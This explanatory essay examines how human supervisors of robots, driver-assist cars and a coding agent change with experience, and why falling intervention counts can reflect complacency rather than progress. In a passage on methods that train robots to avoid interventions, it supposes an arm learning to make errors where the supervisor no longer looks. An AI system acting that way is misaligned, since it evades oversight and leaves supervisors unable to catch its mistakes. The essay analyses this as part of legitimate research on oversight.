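A supervisor's view of a robot may also depend on whether its failures are all of one kind. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely and carried on without a piece. For 18 people it failed in the same way each time, and for the other 36 it failed in three different ways.

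Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure. It did not change significantly with later failures or differ significantly between people who saw one kind of failure and people who saw three. According to the abstract, repeated failures of one kind reduced both trust and perceived intelligence less than failures of different kinds, but only the difference in perceived intelligence was statistically significant, and only after the second failure.

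The robot's response to its own failures had a clearer effect. After it misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged that something had gone wrong. A vague apology and a request for help worked about as well as an exact explanation followed by a repair. A robot can therefore gain trust by acknowledging its errors, even if it doesn't make fewer of them.

### Why trust might rise when the robot does not improve

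Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people's trust rose over several sessions although the robot's error rate was constant. It comes from an experiment that *What Do the Face and Voice Reveal?* (Alzahrani, Nasir and colleagues, 2025) analyses for signs of trust in people's expressions and speech. Alzahrani's doctoral thesis, *Measuring Human’s Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), gives the figures for each session.

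In the experiment, 45 people played a bluffing card game against a computer opponent. Whenever the opponent made a claim about its cards, a small humanoid robot advised the player to accept or reject it. Everyone played four games of about eight minutes in a single day and rated the robot from 0 to 100 per cent after each one. The average ratings were 80, 83, 85 and 85, and the rise from the first game to the third and fourth was statistically significant.

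Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad explain in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* that the robot followed the same predetermined strategy in every session. That strategy could produce more good advice in one game than in another, depending on when the opponent was bluffing, so "constant error rate" is only a loose description of what the researchers controlled. It is safer to say that trust rose although nobody had improved the robot.

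Reliance did not rise with trust. For the 40 players whose recordings Alzahrani analysed, the shares of advice accepted in the four games work out at 77, 78, 71 and 79 per cent. The thesis reports a correlation of 0.98 between trust ratings and the number of times players accepted advice in each game, but players also made more decisions in the later games. The correlation is about −0.2 when calculated with the share of advice accepted instead. Four data points are too few to establish either relationship, but they don't suggest that players were increasingly deferring to the robot.

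The rise in trust may have been unwarranted. The robot used the same strategy in the fourth game as in the first, so players may have rated it higher only because they had grown comfortable with it. They also won about 72 per cent of their games, and winning may have improved their opinion of the robot even if its advice had made little difference. At the packing station, a supervisor whose trust grew in this way could check less without good reason.

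But people may also have had good reason to trust the robot more, because they had learned how it behaved. On two of the 14 items on the trust scale, players rate how predictable and how consistent the robot is, and after four games they know much more about both. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention professional dancers who came to trust an initially unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. A supervisor who knows that the arm handles boxes well but plastic bags badly can work with it more safely than one who knows only its average error rate, and she may reasonably rate it higher.

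Another, simpler explanation is that the advice may have been good from the start and players underrated it at first. The delta rule predicts that their ratings would then rise towards its true quality.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know which advice was right and whether players became better at recognising it. Suppose the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. A player who accepts 78 per cent of its advice regardless of quality will follow wrong advice in 15.6 per cent of all decisions. A player who has learned the robot's weaknesses might accept 95 per cent of the good advice and 10 per cent of the bad. That is also 78 per cent overall, but this player follows wrong advice in only 2 per cent of decisions. If trust rose along with this ability to select good advice, players would be justified in finding the robot more predictable. Overall acceptance rates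 can't show whether players' selection improved.

### Measuring workload from one session to the next

Practice should make supervision less demanding. Workload may have fallen over the five runs of the search-and-rescue experiment, but the operators completed the NASA Task Load Index, a six-scale workload questionnaire, only after the fifth, so there are no earlier scores to compare. The average score was 31 out of 100 under human-initiative control and 37.5 under mixed-initiative control, a difference that was not statistically significant.

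A second task can measure workload on every run, but people also get better at the task itself. Operators under mixed-initiative control gave 6.6 correct answers to the object puzzle when they did it alone before the experiment, 7.8 during their first run and 8.5 during their fifth. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software lightened the load, leaving people more attention for the puzzle. But these operators did worst when they had no robot to control, which practice at the puzzle can explain and a lighter load can't. The rise between the first and fifth runs would be better evidence of a falling workload, but it was not significant.

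Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. Alzahrani measured 43 people's heart rate and skin temperature during an earlier card game in which the robot was their opponent. During decisions to trust the robot, average heart rate fell from 108 beats per minute in the first session to 103 in the fourth, while skin temperature rose from 27.8 to 28.5 °C. A similar fall in a supervisor's heart rate might mean that the work had become easier, or only that she had calmed down after arriving.

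Missing data can also produce misleading differences. Alzahrani reports that skin temperature averaged 25.2 °C when people distrusted the robot and 28.3 °C when they trusted it. But the standard deviation was 1.3 degrees for trust and 8.8 for distrust, and indoor skin temperature does not normally vary between people by as much as 8.8 degrees. Roughly the same low average and wide spread would result if about one person in nine never decided to distrust the robot and their missing value was counted as zero.

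Repeating the workload questionnaire after every session would avoid these problems but introduce others. The overall score depends on weights as well as ratings, so it can fall even when a supervisor rates no part of the work as easier. The packing supervisor in the earlier example scored 47, with mental demand weighted most heavily, then effort, time pressure and frustration. If ten weeks later she gave all six scales the same ratings but weighted time pressure most heavily, then frustration, mental demand and effort, her score would fall to 41.

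Her standard for each rating can also shift, as it did after the hectic December in the earlier example, and this can hide an increase in work. Suppose she rates each session against the hardest work she can imagine. At first that is ten difficult grasps a minute, so she rates a session with six at 60. After a holiday rush with 15 a minute, she would rate the same session at 40. If the work has meanwhile increased to 7.5 difficult grasps a minute, she will rate it at 50, which is 10 points lower than her first rating even though the demand has risen by a quarter.

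Practice can also raise workload ratings. A new supervisor may find the work easy because she doesn't yet know what can go wrong. Once she learns that the gripper's angle predicts a dropped bottle, she has one more thing to check on every grasp. She may report more mental demand in her second session than in her first, even though the robot is the same and she is doing the job better.

Researchers can check whether a supervisor's idea of hard work has changed by asking her to rate the workload of the first session again after the last one. If she originally gave it 60 and now gives it 40, her idea of hard work has probably changed, unless she has forgotten how hard the session was. They could instead have her supervise the same recorded set of grasps every few weeks and rate the workload each time. Because the recording stays the same, a falling rating could not be due to changes in the robot,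 but she might have become more skilled or changed her idea of hard work. Her speed and the number of errors she caught would help researchers tell which.

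## Intervention counts in robot-learning studies

The robots in the experiments on practice did not learn, although some participants thought they did. In robot-learning studies the robot does learn, and researchers often report a falling share of human control as one of the benefits. Most of these studies have only a few supervisors, and they rarely measure how those supervisors change. Such changes matter more when the robot learns, because engineers train its next version on what the supervisor corrects and what she lets pass.

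### The supervised-deployment loop

Like the packing arm, the robots in these studies cycle through supervised work, retraining and redeployment. *Robot Learning on the Job*, the study with the gear-fitting robot, presented Sirius, an early system of this kind, in 2022. Researchers still compare newer methods with it.

Sirius starts with a model trained on a small number of human demonstrations. Its developers treat the human and the robot as one team, which chooses actions according to

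π(a | s) = I(s) × π_H(a | s) + [1 − I(s)] × π_R(a | s).

Here *s* is the current state of the task and *a* is an action. π_R is the probability that the robot's model chooses that action, and π_H is the probability that the human would. I(s) is 1 when the human is in control and 0 when the robot is. They measure workload as the expected value of I(s) over the states the team encounters. This is the intervention rate, expressed as the share of running time in which the human is in control.

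Because I depends only on the state, the formula does not account for habituation, which changes how a supervisor reacts to the same situation.

The human share of control fell over three rounds in all four of Sirius's tasks, two simulated and two real. The developers also tested the models without human help, in 100 trials per saved version in simulation and 32 on the real robot, and the success rate rose, which shows that the robot did improve. It is less clear how much of the fall in human control came from that improvement. *Robot Learning on the Job* acknowledges that only one operator supervised each task, so the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk. It also calls its measure of workload simplistic.

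A raw count of human-controlled steps could not have shown a change in the operator's workload in this study, because each round lasted until the operator had supplied a fixed amount of intervention data, equal to a third of the initial demonstrations. If an operator had intervened half as often, the round would have lasted about twice as long, and the next model would have trained on about twice as many of the robot's own actions.

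Results can differ greatly between operators. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, had three operators with different amounts of experience supervise the same task. The share of running time under human control, counted from the start of the study, fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent for the first operator, from 34.6 to 19.9 for the second and from 16.4 to 14.7 for the third. The second operator's final share was still higher than the other two operators' starting shares. A study with only one of these operators could have reported a fall of anywhere from less than 2 to almost 15 percentage points, depending on the operator.

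### How a missed error enters the training data

Sirius sorts recorded actions into four classes: the initial demonstrations, human interventions, the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention, and all its other actions. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. The training method treats those 15 actions as poor and gives them no weight. Interventions get half the total weight, however few there are. The robot's other actions stay in the training data as acceptable examples.

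When the supervisor lets an error pass, no intervention flags it, so the training software treats it like a good action. The developers found indirect evidence that this does harm. In two simulated tasks, the next model performed worse when they treated the actions before interventions like any other robot action instead of singling them out.

This example uses invented numbers to trace the effect over two rounds. A packing arm handles 200 plastic bags per round and at first grasps 80 of them badly. The supervisor never stops a good grasp, and all her corrections are good. Corrections and accepted grasps each get half the weight in training. After retraining, the arm's share of bad grasps equals the weighted share of bad grasps in the previous round's training data.

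| | Attentive supervisor | Habituating supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Round 1:** bad grasps | 80 | 80 |
| Stopped | 75 | 50 |
| Missed, and kept as acceptable | 5 | 30 |
| Bad grasps among those accepted | 5 of 125 (4%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| **Round 2:** bad grasps | 4 (2% of 200) | 20 (10% of 200) |
| Stopped | 4 | 4 |
| Missed, and kept as acceptable | 0 | 16 |

Both supervisors intervene four times in the second round, but the habituating supervisor's arm is wrong five times as often as the other supervisor's. Her arm has also improved, because her corrections still count for half of its training. The errors she misses slow its progress but don't reverse it, and the next version would still grasp about 8 of 200 bags badly.

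In practice, Sirius keeps data from earlier rounds, which dilutes the effect of any one week. Every Sirius episode also ended in success, so an error that the operator let pass was a minor one, like a crushed corner, rather than a failure, like a dropped bottle. When storage runs out, the best-performing version of Sirius first deletes the episodes with the fewest interventions, which would remove many missed errors along with a lot of good work.

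A supervisor can also react too late. If her reaction time grows from two seconds to four, the first two seconds of each error remain in Sirius's data as acceptable behaviour. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied this problem with simulated cars and a simulated humanoid. In their model, the supervisor steps in once the total error over a recent window exceeds a threshold. They raised the threshold as the robot improved, to imitate a person who trusts it more and pays less attention.

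Robots learned less from late interventions than from prompt ones. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree. The car can learn from this to avoid trees, but not to stay on the road. Their remedy uses the supervisor's report of how late each intervention was. That could help when a supervisor deliberately waited to see whether the robot would recover, as some in their study did. But a supervisor who had stopped noticing small errors would have nothing to report.

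Some methods never train the robot to imitate its own actions. Ankile and colleagues' *Mulligan* method sends a robot back to positions where it has failed and trains it to imitate only the human-controlled parts of successful episodes. In one simulated task, adding the robot's own successful stretches to the training data lowered its success rate by 3.4 percentage points. Using only human-controlled data keeps the robot from copying errors the supervisor missed, but doesn't provide corrections for them.

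Other methods train the robot to avoid interventions, which makes the count an even worse measure of progress. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that a simulated lander can avoid intervention by landing successfully or by staying away from the ground. A packing arm trained this way might learn to make its errors where the supervisor no longer looks.

When several people supervise the same robot, one person's habits can affect what the others have to correct. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) tested this in a simulated delivery task by rerunning the robot's training without one user's corrections. The other users then intervened in somewhat different places and for different reasons, such as speed or a wrong drop position, but the number of corrections per session changed no more than chance would explain.

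### When people intervene, and how good their corrections are

Sirius labels data on the assumption that the robot was doing badly just before an intervention and that the human then did better. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions. Eight people with experience of remote robot control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference model to estimate how close the arm was to success and how much each action helped.

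By this measure, the robot's individual actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. People stepped in when progress had stalled over a longer stretch. In held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61 per cent of the steps with an intervention, while a rule based on single bad actions caught 45 per cent. Stalled progress is still a weak predictor, since people were intervening in only 18 per cent of the steps that the rule flagged.

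If supervisors react mainly to stalling, they may not intervene in errors that don't slow the robot. This fits the tunnel experiment, in which few people noticed that the robot was driving smoothly in the wrong direction. Supervisors could likewise fail to correct an arm that crushes a corner without pausing. The mistake that causes a stall may also happen well before the stall, outside the two seconds that Sirius marks as poor.

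The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, and 30.1 per cent of whole takeovers left the arm further from its goal than before. These figures probably understate how well people did. A person may grasp an object from the left when the reference model prefers the right, and Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that both can work. A person may also back the arm away from the goal briefly before a second attempt.

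Even so, an intervention is weak evidence that the robot's action was wrong. Poor corrections also become more influential as interventions become rarer, because Sirius divides half of the total weight among all the corrections, however few there are. In the illustration above, each of the habituating supervisor's 50 corrections in the first round has 1 per cent of the weight, and each of her four in the second round has 12.5 per cent. Q-OIL instead gives the robot a small reward for actions like the human's, and whether the robot keeps those actions depends on success at the task.

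The size of the difference between methods also depends on whether takeovers are counted or timed. When a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers, less than half the 36 needed by the best competing method. The human's share of control steps was just over a quarter lower, at 18.1 per cent under Q-OIL compared with 25.2 per cent under the other method.

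Some systems alert a person when the robot may need help, so the person doesn't have to watch for errors. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares the robot's behaviour with successful demonstrations and alerts an operator when they differ too much. Over several rounds, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 under Sirius. The researchers present this as reduced reliance on people.

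Using a detector removes the effect of supervisors' boredom on the intervention rate, but the rate then depends on where engineers set the detector's threshold. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95 per cent. Suppose the detector is right 95 per cent of the time with both good and bad attempts, and the robot fails in 80 of 1,000 attempts. The detector will raise 76 justified alerts and 46 false ones, so more than a third of its calls for help will be unnecessary. It will also miss four failures, and nobody will be watching for them.

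### Checking whether the users have changed

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) checked whether their users had changed during the study. They had 35 people, none of them engineers, teach simulated robots by typing instructions, such as telling a robot dog to sit down and give a high five. A language model turned each instruction into code, and the user watched the result and typed a correction if it was wrong. The researchers then retrained the language model on the successful sessions.

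The best version raised the success rate on tasks outside the training data from 39.4 to 66.3 per cent. The average number of messages in a successful session, including the opening instruction, fell from 2.4 to 1.9, so the average number of corrections fell from 1.4 to 0.9. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the retrained model's successes probably include harder tasks that the old model would have failed.

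The users might simply have become better teachers. To limit this, Liang and colleagues held practice sessions with each type of robot before collecting data. They tested the retrained versions on the same days, and the software randomly assigned a model to each session without telling the user which. Between the first and second halves of the study, users' success with the unchanged base model changed by an average of −0.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.3 per cent.

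This is good evidence that better teaching did not cause the 27-point gain. If all 35 users contributed to the comparison, the average change was probably between −4 and +3 points. Users also did not know when they were using a retrained model, so they could not have favoured it because they expected it to be better.

The control is weaker evidence that the users stayed the same. They judged each session's success themselves, so if they became more skilled but also harder to please, the two changes could cancel out. Some users may have changed by ten points or more in either direction, although chance would produce part of that spread. The comparison also began after the practice sessions, so it leaves out the period when people usually learn fastest.

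Most importantly, the base model failed in most sessions, which gave users little opportunity to become complacent. Users might still stop checking a model that nearly always succeeds, but the comparison could not have shown this because it covered only the base model.

Liang and colleagues also asked users to rate their workload at the end of each day on four of the six NASA-TLX scales: mental demand, effort, performance and frustration. Among the 13 who completed the questionnaires, none of these ratings differed significantly between their first and last days. With so few people, only a large change would probably have been detected.

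### Testing the robot without help

In *Mulligan*, Ankile and colleagues test the robot separately from supervised work. They ran 2,550 test episodes in which nobody helped the robot, across three real tasks (putting a marker in a holder, a nut on a peg and a cable into two clips). The starting positions were new to the models. The operator saw only an anonymous label for each model, and the labels changed with every starting position.

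The paper does not use interventions as a record of failures because operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible. Some takeovers therefore interrupt episodes in which the robot would have succeeded.

During supervised work, the human-robot teams completed 98 per cent of 1,009 episodes. That rate matters to a company that needs its orders packed while the robot learns, but it is weak evidence of what the robot can do alone. In the last round of the cable task, the team completed all 88 episodes that began under the robot's control, while the model trained on the results completed 17 of 50 by itself.

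The blind labels kept the operator from favouring one method, but the operator could still change gradually over the study. Ankile collected most of the demonstrations and corrections, and would have gained practice with each round. That practice may explain some of the decline in human control. The unaided tests are much less open to this problem.

The share of frames under human control generally fell over the rounds. It was similar with ordinary and targeted starting positions, although targeting produced better robots. Ankile and colleagues suspected that the harder starting positions were hiding the difference, so they calculated

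adjusted burden = human-controlled share / failure rate in unaided tests.

Suppose people control 30 per cent of the frames with each of two robots, one of which fails 60 per cent of its unaided tests and the other 30 per cent. The adjusted burden is 0.5 for the first robot and 1.0 for the second. The better robot needs more help relative to its failure rate, as expected if the operator keeps giving it difficult starting positions. In the nut task, the adjusted burden was higher with the targeted method from the third round onwards.

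Ankile and colleagues warn against reading the adjusted burden as a direct measure of how hard the starting positions were, because it also depends on how long each intervention lasts and on the failure rate in the denominator. Changes in the supervisor affect it too. If a robot fails 40 per cent of its tests, and a supervisor takes over in 40 per cent of 20-second episodes for 10 seconds each, she controls the robot 20 per cent of the time and the adjusted burden is 0.5 (20 divided by 40). It drops to 0.25 if practice cuts her takeovers to 5 seconds, or if she becomes complacent and takes over half as often.

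The adjusted burden becomes less reliable as the robot improves, because a small failure rate is hard to measure. After 5 failures in 50 unaided tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 4 and 21 per cent, so the adjusted burden could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. *Mulligan* leaves this uncertainty out of its error bars by treating the measured failure rate as exact.

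## Supervisors of deployed systems over weeks and months

The operators in most robot-learning studies are researchers or a few recruits in a laboratory. Some of the best evidence on how supervisors change over weeks of ordinary use comes from cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. The driver intervenes by taking back control. These cars do not learn from their drivers' corrections, but their makers update the software, sometimes during a study.

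### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, lent volunteers in the Boston area a Volvo S90 to use as their own for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car.

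Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, measured how often the first ten drivers handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. After announcing the results, IIHS found errors in the video coding, and the researchers recoded all the Volvo footage. According to the correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

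Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed these ten drivers again as group A and added two new groups, B with ten drivers and C with nine. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during routine servicing, without the researchers asking, so each group drove with a different version.

Trained analysts watched the video and marked when drivers used a phone by hand, operated the car's controls, ate, drank, groomed themselves, read, or handled objects. All of these count as distraction in the table. The analysts marked hands-off driving separately. They counted only behaviour that lasted at least half a second, on motorway-type roads at more than 25 miles per hour, and left out footage that was too dark to judge.

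The study compares the second fortnight with the first using odds ratios. In group A, drivers using Pilot Assist were distracted for 5.7 per cent of the time in the first fortnight, which gives odds of 5.7 to 94.3, or 0.06. In the second fortnight they were distracted for 18.8 per cent of the time, so the odds were 0.23, about 3.8 times as high. The study's ratio is 3.28 because its model adjusts for repeated observations of the same driver. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no change.

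| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Original | After first update | After both updates |
| Total driving analysed | 35.6 hours | 28.9 hours | 74.3 hours |
| Driving with Pilot Assist | 1.6 → 1.0 hours | 2.4 → 0.6 hours | 18.0 → 7.9 hours |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| **Odds ratio** | **3.28 (0.96–11.2)** | **4.37 (1.20–15.8)** | **0.91 (0.69–1.21)** |
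| Hands off with Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |
| **Odds ratio** | **9.55 (2.73–33.4)** | no estimate | **1.16 (0.26–5.14)** |
| Distracted while driving manually | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |

The ratio for hands-off driving in group A is 9.55, well below the 17 in the IIHS correction. The 2024 study gives a ratio of 17.4 for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the second fortnight, so IIHS may have confused the two ratios.

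Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously. They were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than when driving manually in the first two weeks, but more often in the next two. Group C was distracted for almost a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, about twice as much as in manual driving, and this did not change significantly.

Some of these figures are based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, and were distracted for about nine of those minutes. Nearly all of the distraction was eating, grooming and similar activity, for which the odds ratio was 23.67. The average episode lasted 22 seconds, so the ratio depends on about two dozen episodes, and one driver who often ate at the wheel could account for much of it.

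Use of Pilot Assist also fell in every group. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried the system carefully and then gave it up, which would have made the change in behaviour more pronounced. People who were comfortable with the system would then have done a larger share of the driving in the second fortnight, and average inattention could have risen without any of them becoming less attentive.

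Manual driving provides a partial check on whether the drivers were only getting used to the car. In group A, the odds of distraction in manual driving rose by a factor of 1.39. Dividing 3.28 by 1.39 leaves an increase by a factor of about 2.4 that is specific to Pilot Assist. However, drivers chose when to switch the system on, and may have done so on easy stretches of road where they would have been distracted anyway.

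### Why the updates can't explain the differences

The first update, in June 2017, made the automated steering cut out less often. Before it, the steering often cut out in tunnels, on curves and beside exits without lane markings. Afterwards, a researcher who knew the cars well drove about 60 miles of familiar roads with almost no interruption. Volvo told the researchers that the updates also let drivers do more of the steering themselves before lane centring switched off.

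An improvement like this removes some of the moments that force a driver to take over, so it could reduce both the driver's work and the reminders that the system has limits. The second update, in July 2018, changed the warnings for drivers who take their hands off the wheel. It added a picture of two hands on a steering wheel, which turned from amber to red, and tones that repeated and then pulsed.

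Group C's hands-off episodes averaged 3.8 seconds in the second fortnight, compared with 11.1 seconds in group A. Volvo's representatives considered the shorter episodes consistent with the design. The new warnings may have shortened the episodes, and the smoother steering may have contributed to group C's high level of distraction, but the groups differed in several other ways that could also explain these results.

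The researchers trained the groups differently. Groups A and B heard mostly about the system's limitations and the conditions it was meant for, while Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it before trying it. A driver who has just seen an expert use the system successfully may well start out trusting it more, whichever version is installed.

The recruitment criteria also changed. The first 20 drivers commuted five days a week, with at least half an hour of motorway driving each way. For group C, the researchers required at least 100 miles of motorway driving a week. The analysis included more than twice as much driving from group C's nine drivers as from either other group.

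This difference in exposure could explain why group C did not seem to change. Drivers in group A averaged only 16 minutes of analysed Pilot Assist driving in the whole four weeks. A driver in group C had two hours in the first fortnight, and would have passed 16 minutes in about two days. If people relax after a certain amount of use rather than a certain number of days, group C may have relaxed in the first week, and a two-week average would hide it.

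Ian Reagan, the lead researcher, said of the differences between groups that "we couldn't say for sure they were related to the software changes" (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024). The study also can't show how a supervisor responds to an improvement, because no driver used more than one version. The comparison would have been more informative if some cars had received an update weeks before others and each had kept the same driver throughout.

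More distraction also doesn't prove that driving had become less demanding. Reagan and colleagues contrast their results with on-road research by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers again after six weeks with a partly automated car. At the second test, workload was higher with the automation than in manual driving, and it had fallen since the first test only where the road was simpler.

### Learning to satisfy the attention sensor

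A companion study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), tracked the warnings that a car gives the driver supervising it. The researchers gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system measured attention only by whether the driver turned the wheel slightly. If it detected no turning force for a while, it showed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, the warnings became louder and more prominent, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

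Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, drivers triggered 3,858 warnings and responded too slowly to stop them from escalating only 72 times. From the first week to the fourth, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64 per cent, but this is not good evidence that drivers had become more attentive. Initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, and around the reminders drivers looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often than before.

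Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before a warning escalated. This isn't habituation, because drivers responded to the reminder about half a second faster after the first week. They had practised answering the reminder, which takes only a nudge of the wheel, while watching the road less. A supervisor who must click "accept" within ten seconds could similarly learn to click in time while checking the robot's suggestions less.

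The counts have weaknesses. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough, so a warning does not prove the driver was inattentive. One driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. The analysts examined behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds before and after, so attention during the rest of the driving may have followed a different trend. Tesla also installed 12 versions of the car's software during the study, and Mueller and colleagues did not examine their effects.

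### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash.

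The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator, and had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

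The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It ruled out fatigue, impairment by drugs or alcohol, and lack of experience with the system. It called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and it listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

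Fortune (2019) reports that Uber went from two operators in each test car to one less than five months before the crash, and that the operator was watching a video. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone. One crash can't show that the change caused the operator's inattention, or how common it was among her colleagues.

The investigators could reconstruct where she was looking because a camera inside the car had filmed her. Unlike a record of takeovers, footage from earlier shifts could have shown Uber directly how closely its operators watched the road.

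### Distance per takeover

Developers of self-driving cars often express progress as the distance driven per takeover. This is the intervention rate turned upside down, with miles in place of suggestions, so the same ambiguity applies. If a car makes *λ* errors per mile, the operator stops a share *h* of them, and she also makes *n* needless takeovers per mile, then

distance per takeover = 1 / (λh + n).

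Suppose a test car makes one serious error every 50 miles. The operator stops 90 per cent of these errors and also takes over needlessly once every 100 miles. The table compares two later situations. In one, engineers have halved the car's error rate. In the other, the car is unchanged but the operator watches the road only half the time, though her judgement while watching is as good as before.

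| | Start | Better car | Inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per error | 50 miles | 100 miles | 50 miles |
| **Distance per takeover** | **36 miles** | **53 miles** | **71 miles** |
| **Distance per missed error** | **500 miles** | **1,000 miles** | **91 miles** |

The usual measure shows more progress for the car with the inattentive operator than for the car that actually improved, because the improved car's operator keeps making needless takeovers at the old rate.

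Removing a second operator would also increase the distance per takeover. If two people each notice 80 per cent of errors independently, together they notice 96 per cent. With only one of them, the distance per necessary takeover rises by 20 per cent, and five times as many errors go unnoticed. In practice, two people may distract or rely on each other, so the loss from removing one could be smaller.

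Easier roads increase the distance driven per takeover, just as easier objects lower the packing arm's intervention rate. Counting takeovers per junction or per pedestrian encountered would remove some of this effect.

### A coding agent and its users

The Volvo and Tesla trials together covered 43 drivers. The best records of a much larger group of supervisors come from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each command or change to a file. Users can instead approve everything automatically, and can interrupt the agent while it works.

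People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions.

The longest turns also grew longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across new model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced sharp jumps, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed.

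The smoothness is weaker evidence against the explanation that the models improved than it may appear. Under the delta rule, people's estimates of reliability rise gradually even after a sudden improvement, and different users will discover the improvement at different times.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of sessions. The return from holiday projects to ordinary work may also have changed it. The longest turns could therefore have become shorter without any user becoming more cautious.

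Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the most difficult tasks doubled. Together, these trends are better evidence of a more capable agent than the fall in interventions alone, because they include the results of the work. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and success depended on the user as well as the agent, so both trends could partly reflect staff getting better at giving instructions.

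**Skilled monitoring.** Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise. New users inspect each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. With experience, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also have a better sense of when the agent needs help.

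Later data lend this some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Sessions rated as showing expert knowledge of the task reached a verified success about twice as often as novice sessions. Each expert instruction also led to an average of 12 actions, compared with about five for each novice instruction. However, these ratings measure knowledge of a task, and a person can use the agent hundreds of times without becoming an expert in what she asks it to do.

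The longer chains of action also mean that experienced users could be interrupting more often per turn but less often per action. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions, as novices' do, and experienced users' turns contain 12. Five interruptions per 100 turns would then be one per 100 actions, while nine per 100 turns would be 0.75 per 100 actions, a quarter fewer.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting an error. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

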